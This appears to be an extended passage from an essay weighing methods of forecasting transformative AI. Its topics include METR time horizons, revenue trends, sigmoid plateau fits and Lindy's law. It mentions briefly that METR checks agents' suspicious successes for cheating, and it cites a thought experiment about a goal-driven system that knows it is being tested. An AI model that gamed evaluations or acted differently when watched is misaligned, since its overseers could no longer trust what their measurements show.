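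Bio Anchors is therefore a counterexample to the idea that theoretical forecasts always err towards early dates. Its median could still prove right, since transformative AI has not arrived, but few forecasters now expect to wait that long. Yudkowsky had said in advance that the date was too late. He expected a new approach to AI to make transformative AI arrive sooner, whereas Alexander thinks the existing approach advanced faster than Cotra assumed. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit, because models that spend longer reasoning before they answer have been an important source of recent progress, and Cotra's forecast did not include them.

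### Did Cotra choose a respectable date?

Some critics think the date in Cotra's bio anchors report came out late for social reasons. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* wrote that any bureaucracy can find a sincere person to write a 169-page report whose conclusion "doesn't shock the bureaucracy". On this view, if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithmic progress, some other number would have changed to keep the date reasonable. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and said the change came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events.

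In her defence, Cotra (2020) called *Draft report on AI timelines* a draft and said that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She knew of only two papers that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, so she had few figures to choose from. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part and that many readers would want to change her assumption. In the simplified calculation, her decision to slow the published rate adds about four years. That is too little to explain most of the error, even if she made the decision for the wrong reasons.

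Critics reply that her 2022 revision included about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. But the revision came before the release of ChatGPT, which did far more to change what people considered a reasonable date. The charge is also very hard to disprove, because a sincere forecaster who was wrong about algorithms would have written much the same report. Anyone can check the figure for algorithmic progress without guessing at motives, and that check exposed the error.

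### Thought experiments and fire alarms

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defended a limited role for theory in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays from 2022. The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that a large amount of something can behave in ways that a small amount does not. Uranium, for example, starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. Steinhardt saw the same pattern in AI. As language models grew, they became able to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so. He argued that forecasters who look only at current systems will miss the next such change.

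Steinhardt therefore recommended comparing future AI with several things, including current systems, human beings and the idealised agents of thought experiments. For example, a forecaster might imagine what a very capable system would do if it had its own goals and knew that its developers were testing it. The answer is unlikely to be right in detail, but it can draw attention to behaviour that no existing system shows. Steinhardt did not want theory to replace data, and he argued in the same series that experimental findings often apply to later systems better than philosophically minded researchers expect. Using several comparisons seems better than ignoring thought experiments, although forecasters must still decide how much weight each comparison deserves.

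Yudkowsky raised a more urgent objection to waiting for data in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who were alone, but by only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without embarrassment, and he expected no equivalent signal before AGI. Experts might still say AGI is decades away shortly before it is built. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later.

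Yudkowsky's argument is more useful as a warning about when to act than as a way to predict when AGI will arrive. If there would be no alarm whether AGI is near or far, the lack of one is not evidence that AGI is near. But the argument does show that demanding direct evidence is risky, because evidence strong enough to convince everyone might come too late for anyone to prepare. A good deal of evidence has come before transformative AI, including METR's measurements of task length and AI companies' revenue, and forecasters who waited for data can now use it. This evidence hasn't worked as an alarm, though, because forecasters still disagree about what it shows.

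## Slow trends in the economy and fast trends in AI

Forecasters who distrust abstract argument can extrapolate from measured trends instead, but the trends relevant to AI suggest conflicting forecasts. Rich economies have grown at roughly the same modest rate for well over a century. The tasks that AI systems can complete, however, are getting about ten times longer every year, and Anthropic's revenue grew nearly sevenfold a year between 2023 and 2026. These trends cannot all continue for long, so a conservative forecaster has to decide which will stop.

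### Two per cent a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870, which doubles it every 35 years. Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers in that time, and none of these moved growth far from 2% for long. A forecaster who extends this trend can still think AI is important, because earlier inventions kept growth at 2% and AI may be the next to do so. Many economists expect something close to this.

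Big inventions also spread slowly. The economic historian Paul David studied the electrification of American factories in a 1990 paper. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and their share took about twenty more years to reach half. At first, owners swapped one big steam engine for one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, then fell back about ten years later.

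The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish better AI methods from useful products, and useful products from widespread adoption, which is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They also doubt that ChatGPT's quick success shows rapid adoption. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

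Narayanan and Kapoor later qualified their position in a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree partly about whether such a system is coming. Kapoor remains doubtful about AI's ability to do open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, he was not surprised when METR's November tests found models weak on tasks that need judgement.

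AI companies have adopted AI much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of AI in October at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September. But people who build AI agents don't have to rebuild a factory or wait for a regulator before using them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to them least.

### Growth over thousands of years

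The steady 2% growth rate depends on starting the record in about 1870. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He thinks that after another change of that size, the economy might double within weeks. But two earlier changes are too few to predict when a third would come.

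David Roodman fitted a single curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy. In his model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy can support more people and more invention. Each doubling is quicker than the last, and this has a strange consequence. Suppose the next doubling takes 24 years, as growth of 3% implies, and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

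24 + 16 + 10.7 + … = 24 / (1 − 2/3) = 72 years

Roodman's best fit reached infinite output in 2047. He did not believe this would happen, but he took the result as a reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural state of the economy. In recent decades, the economy has grown more slowly than his model predicts.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, disputed in 2020 whether the data show a smooth acceleration. Estimates of output before modern times rest mostly on population estimates, many of which are little better than guesses. He thought a few separate jumps would fit the record about as well as one accelerating curve. If the industrial revolution was a single change with its own causes, the record gives no reason to think another is due.

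Garfinkel's objection seems strong enough to rule out using Roodman's curve as a timetable. It does less to restore confidence in growth of 2% a year, because Garfinkel also accepts that growth rose enormously when the economy industrialised. The long record shows that growth rates can change a great deal, but it provides almost no evidence about when they will.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

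On the fast side, forecasters rely most on METR's measurements of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has six main steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version from January 2026 has 228.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
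3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that its success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half. The left side of the formula is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β.
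6. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

Suppose an agent has a β of 0.7 and a time horizon of four hours, meaning it completes four-hour tasks half the time. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter, so the left side of the formula is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, which corresponds to a success rate of about 80%.

An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

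The growth rate in the length of tasks AI can do depends on which models the forecaster includes. In January, METR (2026) gave separate doubling times for models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year takes about 5.6 more doublings.

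| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From week-long to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.7 years |

A conservative forecaster could reasonably choose the slowest rate, but that would push back the forecast date for year-long tasks by only about a year and a half. The choice of starting date matters far less here than it does for economic growth.

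The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January version that were at least eight hours long. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell where the model's limit was. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

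### What the minutes measure

In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to using human time to measure a task's difficulty. They praised the care that went into METR's tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph* but called the premise flawed. A task can take a person a long time for reasons that don't make it hard for a machine.

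METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

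Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, this score matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's trend line therefore seems to describe a real rise in software ability, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. They warn about longer tasks, because the data stop at about 30 hours and difficulty might level off again or rise steeply beyond that. Today's models are well past the flat stretch in the data, but extending the trend to year-long tasks assumes that difficulty will not rise steeply.

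In other kinds of work, the time a task takes humans can be a weak predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own study of video understanding and the broad set of job tasks that Mertens and colleagues examined. A single time horizon for "all work" might therefore not mean much.

### Doubts about messy work

METR admits that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. The tasks don't involve other people, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR should have made its most realistic results the headline. No model passed 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks. He also considers the sample of human testers small and biased towards METR's own circle.

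Those are reasons to distrust the level of the time horizons, but they are weaker reasons to distrust the growth. Witkin's figure covers models from early 2025 and before, and METR found in its original paper that success on messy tasks was rising about as fast as on tidy ones. Matrice Jacobine, a commenter on Schubert's essay, pointed to other organisations that had found doubling times of about four months using different tasks and people.

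Records of real work are better evidence. In March 2026, agents at OpenAI succeeded on an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. At METR's latest rate it would have nearly quadrupled, so progress on real work looks somewhat slower but still very fast. The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may have changed how they choose. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models.

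*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If performance on real work simply lagged behind the benchmark, a factor of 33 would be about a year and a half of progress at METR's rate. But OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly than METR's rate from June to October, so the lag was growing. This is compatible with the fast progress on longer tasks if agents are improving at hard work faster than they are becoming reliable at easy work, though reliability probably matters more to most employers.

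*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A pass mark that every model fails cannot show how quickly they are approaching it, so the tests are better evidence of how far benchmarks can mislead than of how quickly models are improving.

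METR has also tried measuring progress in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human worker achieve the same improvement. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. Of six models in July 2026, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made useful progress, and none could compete with people on budgets above about $3,300. Newer models have since replaced both. The pattern still fits the records from OpenAI and Google, because agents did well with small budgets and then stopped producing good ideas.

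Progress may also be accelerating. Using an index of benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

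### Can revenue keep growing?

Schubert trusts revenue even more than benchmarks. Hype can explain why investors overpay for a company's shares, he argues, but it is a weaker explanation for what customers spend, since people who use AI every day should know whether it helps them. He thinks that, on plausible extrapolations, AI will be a large share of the economy within ten years.

Yarrow Bouchard replied by carrying the extrapolation further. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue converted to a yearly rate, grew from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. This is a 300-fold increase in three years. If it continued for six more:

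$30 billion × 300 = $9 trillion in 2029

$9 trillion × 300 = $2.7 quadrillion in 2032

World output is about $111 trillion a year, so one company's sales would be 24 times as large as today's world economy. These figures are correct, but to become 24 times larger in six years, the world economy would have to grow by 70% a year, not the 54% Bouchard estimates. Revenue also differs from output, because sales from one firm to another count towards revenue each time, and total sales are roughly twice total output. Even allowing for this difference, the extrapolation is still implausible, because at its recent growth rate Anthropic's revenue would exceed today's world output in a little over four years.

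Bouchard argues that any growing company gives absurd results if its growth continues for long enough. Bouchard's example is Jersey Mike's Subs, a sandwich chain whose revenue was $4.2 billion in 2025 and had been growing by about 15% a year. Bouchard calculates that its revenue would exceed the present American economy in 30 years, but it would reach only about $280 billion by then and would need more than 60 years to overtake the economy. The error weakens the comparison, because a sandwich chain can grow at 15% for decades without contradicting anything else we expect, whereas the two trends Bouchard compares will conflict by about 2030.

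Bouchard is right that both trends can't continue, and revenue growth will almost certainly slow. Investors seem to agree. Bouchard calculated that a company on course for $9 trillion of revenue in 2029 should be worth at least $4.6 trillion, even on very cautious assumptions, but Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November, according to the Associated Press.

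But growth had not slowed by early May, when the commenter JoshYou put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $45 billion, about 50% more than a month earlier. And the case for transformative AI doesn't depend on revenue reaching quadrillions of dollars. Someone replying to Bouchard estimated that the world spends around $35 trillion a year on knowledge work and that AI is worth about six times what its users pay for it. On those figures, AI revenue of about $6 trillion a year would correspond to replacing all knowledge work, and $1–3 trillion with strong growth would be good evidence that this was coming.

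Both inputs are weak. The $35 trillion is an AI model's estimate, and competition or scarce computing power could easily change the ratio of six. Revenue of $1 trillion could also come from tools that make people more productive without replacing them. But the reply answers Bouchard's main point, because even a trend that breaks long before it becomes impossible to sustain can transform the economy first.

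### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that extrapolating revenue supports long timelines. He first estimated the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. Labour receives about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so a simple estimate for the world is $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs.

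Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. If its exponential growth continued, revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown in a nearly straight line, by about $20 billion a quarter. At that rate, reaching $20 trillion would take 1,000 quarters, or 250 years. Erdil considered 250 years far too pessimistic and eight years too optimistic. Internet companies' revenue had doubled every year during the 1990s, but after inflation it doubled at most twice more in the next quarter of a century. He settled on a growth rate that falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

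The table applies three assumptions to Anthropic's revenue, starting from $45 billion in May 2026 and its average growth since 2023.

| Future growth | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7-fold every year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Doubling every year | 2030 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | 2029 | 2036 | 2045 |

The last date happens to match Erdil's median for the automation of remote work, although he started from a different company's figures. His assumption greatly changes the date for reaching $20 trillion but has little effect on the date for $1 trillion. Even a forecaster who expects a marked slowdown should therefore take seriously the possibility that AI companies will be as large as today's biggest industries by the early 2030s.

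Erdil's assumption is reasonable, but it came from a judgement about which earlier industries AI resembles, not from the trend. Anthropic's revenue has not followed it so far. JoshYou estimates that this revenue grew by about 800% in 2025, and it tripled in one quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it about 80-fold over a full year. Anthropic probably took some of this revenue from competitors, so the revenue of the whole industry would be a better test.

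His other arguments were about computing power. Software alone might improve AI very quickly once AI can do AI research, but he gave only about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of this kind within a decade, because researchers also need chips for experiments. He guessed that AI would need at least as much computation as the people it replaced. The brains of everyone alive might perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 performed about 4 × 10²¹, less than a two-thousandth of that. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the brains' total in 20 years. This estimate, like the Bio Anchors report, depends on an untested comparison between brains and computers, so a conservative has more reason to trust the revenue figures.

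Erdil expects economic growth to accelerate sharply from 2% once AI has automated much of the economy, because its output would then pay for more chips, data and research. He put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at about 30%.

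## How long a trend can be expected to last

Erdil had to guess how quickly AI revenue growth would slow, because he could not work it out from past figures. The growth of METR's time horizons poses the same problem. It has to end eventually, but it could end at 100 hours or at 100,000.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. The number of people who have caught a disease in an epidemic often follows one, because the disease spreads faster and faster until it runs out of people to infect. The usual formula, with h as the time horizon at time t, is

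h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when the curve has reached half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). A ceiling ten times higher, with a correspondingly later inflection point, produces almost exactly the same early curve.

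The two curves separate slowly. A sigmoid is 5% below the exponential when it reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 20% below when it reaches 20%. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. For the most affected models, the correction was as large as the gap between an exponential and a sigmoid at 20% of its ceiling. METR does not fit sigmoids to its data because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. A forecaster can instead watch the doubling time, which lengthens on a sigmoid and reaches twice its original length at the inflection point.

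Even a visible bend in the trend might come from the measurements. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model that improved steadily would pass quickly through that range and then seem to slow down. A shortage of hard tasks can also hide further progress, and METR acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set contained few tasks that the newest models could not do.

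### A plateau predicted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

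A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after the inflection date and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passed close to GPT-5 would level off below about 4.6 hours.

The sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a two-minute horizon and a two-hour one. Squared errors in the horizon itself depend almost entirely on the few most recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

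They also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without working through a problem step by step, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to do so. Such training began with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. The two γs are constants. Each component follows its own sigmoid, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability had begun to level off because of the cost of ever larger models, but reasoning was improving so fast that the product of the two still looked exponential. Once reasoning levelled off too, progress would stop unless researchers found another breakthrough of similar size.

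The simple sigmoid failed almost at once. On 20 February, 11 days after the paper's date, METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine. METR later lowered the estimate to 12 hours, but even the bottom of the new interval, 5 hours, was above the sigmoid's implied ceiling. The comparison is not exact because METR scored this model on its larger set of tasks. The paper also left out Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, although METR had published results for both before 9 February.

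The two-component model took longer to test, because its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026. By November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, according to the update by Kinniment and colleagues. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown since GPT-5 to only about 11 hours. Progress had moved well above METR's exponential rather than falling below it. Company records of real work show slower growth, but Ge and colleagues were forecasting METR's measure.

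They had presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They were right that the data available in 2025 could not rule out a plateau, but those data also could not show that one had begun.

### A rule for trends that nobody understands

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reviewed Bio Anchors, mocked this and other sigmoid forecasts that leveled off too early in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that all exponentials end, but complains that people who point this out about AI rarely have any reason to think the trend will end soon.

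The best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand its cause. Forecasters understand some of the causes of AI progress, such as the cost of data centres, but they don't know why larger models keep getting better or whether that will continue. Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about the cause should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law.

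The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend is T years old and will last L years in total. If the observer has arrived at a random moment in its life, T/L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will end within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign giving the time since it last erupted. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the chance of another in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

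Alexander counts about seven years of rapid AI progress, from 2019 to 2026, so the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%. It has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years, a 25% chance of lasting another 21 and a 10% chance of lasting another 63. Alexander writes that it should last seven more years "on average", but seven is the median. The mean is infinite, because the chance of the trend lasting a given time falls too slowly as that time increases.

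This is almost the same as Laplace's rule. If each year is a trial and the trend has survived seven, Laplace's rule gives a 2/10 chance that it ends in the next two, and as the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 2/9. So a conservative who uses Laplace's rule to argue that AGI is unlikely soon because 70 years have passed without it needs a reason to reject Alexander's use of nearly the same formula.

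Alexander concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level. They should either offer a model of AI progress or explain why they don't use the rule. That is a fair demand of people who are sure that progress is about to stop. But the rule gives an even chance that the trend ends by 2033, so expecting a plateau within several years is hardly an extraordinary claim. The trend could also end because growth speeds up.

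### Choosing when the trend began

The answer depends on the starting date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, when the field of AI began | 70 years | 3% |
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 13% |
| 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% |
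| 2024, when METR's fastest trend began | 2 years | 50% |

AI could keep improving for decades even if METR's current doubling time lasted only another year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, treats the recent pace as a separate phase, with horizons growing about tenfold a year compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November, so the prediction has one more year to come true. It improves on the duration rule by giving a cause that others can check.

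### Choosing when to look

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised the random-moment argument in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and had calculated a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that the assumption does not justify such predictions. Half of all the things an observer might come across at a random moment will be in the first half of their lives, but once the observer knows a thing's age, the relevant comparison is with other things that reached that age. A 12-year-old dog, for example, has much less than an even chance of reaching 24, because very few dogs live that long. As Caves explained in a 2008 paper on the same rule, the forecast then depends on how long such things usually last.

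The rule is correct if half of the trends that last seven years also last 14, half of those last 28, and so on. If only a quarter lasted twice as long each time, a seven-year-old trend would have a 40% chance of ending within two years. If about 70% did, the chance would be 12%. Nobody has good statistics on how long technological trends last, so the rule's 22% is a reasonable middle value with a wide range around it.

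*The Lindy Effect*, a paper summarised by skybrian, takes a related approach based on the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in the next moment given that it has survived so far. For a dog the hazard rises with age, for a radioactive atom it stays constant, and under Alexander's rule it falls. For AI progress, the hazard would rise if companies were using up the available electricity, money or data, and would fall if surviving earlier shortages showed that they were good at getting around them.

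People don't look at trends at random moments, either. METR first published its graph in 2025, six years into the trend, and most people heard of it because the growth was already remarkable. If trends tend to become famous late in their lives, the rule will overestimate how long they last.

### Bouchard's counterexamples

Yarrow Bouchard replied that Lindy's law is comedians' folklore and that Alexander offers no evidence for it. One of Bouchard's counterexamples is a driver who has gone 100 metres and sees a wall 10 metres ahead. This driver should not expect to go another 100 metres, but Alexander meant the rule for people who cannot see what will end the trend.

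Bouchard also mentions the stock market, where buying the shares that rose most over the past three years doesn't reliably beat the market over the next three. Another commenter answered that such shares tend to keep rising for a while before they fall back. Either way, shares are a special case, because investors who spot a predictable rise buy at once and so eliminate the later rise, whereas expecting AI models to improve doesn't stop them from improving.

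A third objection is that someone who applied the rule to a show every day would always predict that it was halfway through its run, even on its last day. That is true, but the median forecast would be too short throughout the first half of the run and too long throughout the second, so the rule gives the right odds over the whole run. It does not help a forecaster recognise the last day. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, which tests the rule on the wooden carts that bathers once used at the seaside, also discusses how often a forecaster should update and what exactly is supposed to survive.

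Bouchard mainly demands a causal explanation. Bouchard quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who compares predicting that a trend will continue, without explaining why, to saying that a wizard did it. A causal explanation is better than a rule of thumb, but people who predict a plateau need one too. Bouchard gives AGI much less than a 0.01% chance in the next decade. Alexander's rule gives a 41% chance that the AI trend lasts another decade, so doubts about extrapolation alone can't justify Bouchard's estimate. It also depends on a theory that AGI, if anyone ever builds it, will bear no meaningful resemblance to today's systems.

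The causal evidence covers only a short period. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also explains that much of the evidence Anthropic removed was open to several interpretations.

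Causal reasoning can also be too pessimistic, because the current source of progress is easier to see than its replacement. In 2024, someone could have been right that larger models were bringing smaller gains and still have failed to foresee the effect of reasoning models. But the next source of progress may not arrive before the current one runs out. AI research went through slumps from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, although chess programs kept improving through both.

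### Solar panels, birth rates and aircraft

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is Alexander's best-known example of calling a plateau too early. Year after year, its World Energy Outlook showed new solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing. The IEA describes its main projections as scenarios based on governments' existing policies, not as forecasts. But people used them as forecasts, and new policies and cheaper panels were among the main things those people needed to know about.

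Alexander also cites the United Nations, which has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off. Birth rates must level off eventually because they cannot fall below zero. South Korea's may have stopped falling last year, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. In both cases, forecasters correctly saw that the trend had a limit but wrongly assumed that it was close.

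Other trends did stop. Aircraft got faster for decades as engineers moved from propellers to jets, but the official speed record of about 3,530 km/h dates from 1976. In that year, the duration rule, counting from the first powered flight in 1903, would have given the trend an even chance of lasting until 2049 and only a 3% chance of ending within two years. Faster flight was already physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, had flown about twice as fast in 1967. But as Alexander says, nobody wanted to pay for the next kind of aircraft. World population growth has also slowed since its rate peaked about 60 years ago, with roughly a billion people added every 12 years since then.

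Alexander chose his examples because they embarrassed people who expected a plateau, and a critic could easily collect examples of the opposite kind. A fairer test would apply the same method to many technologies, regardless of how their trends turned out. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 53 technologies. They pretended to be at various dates in the past, extended each technology's recent cost trend, and compared the result with what happened next.

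They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock. If K is the typical size of a shock, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has an error with variance of roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate from only m years of data. The full formula also allows for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and it described the actual errors well.

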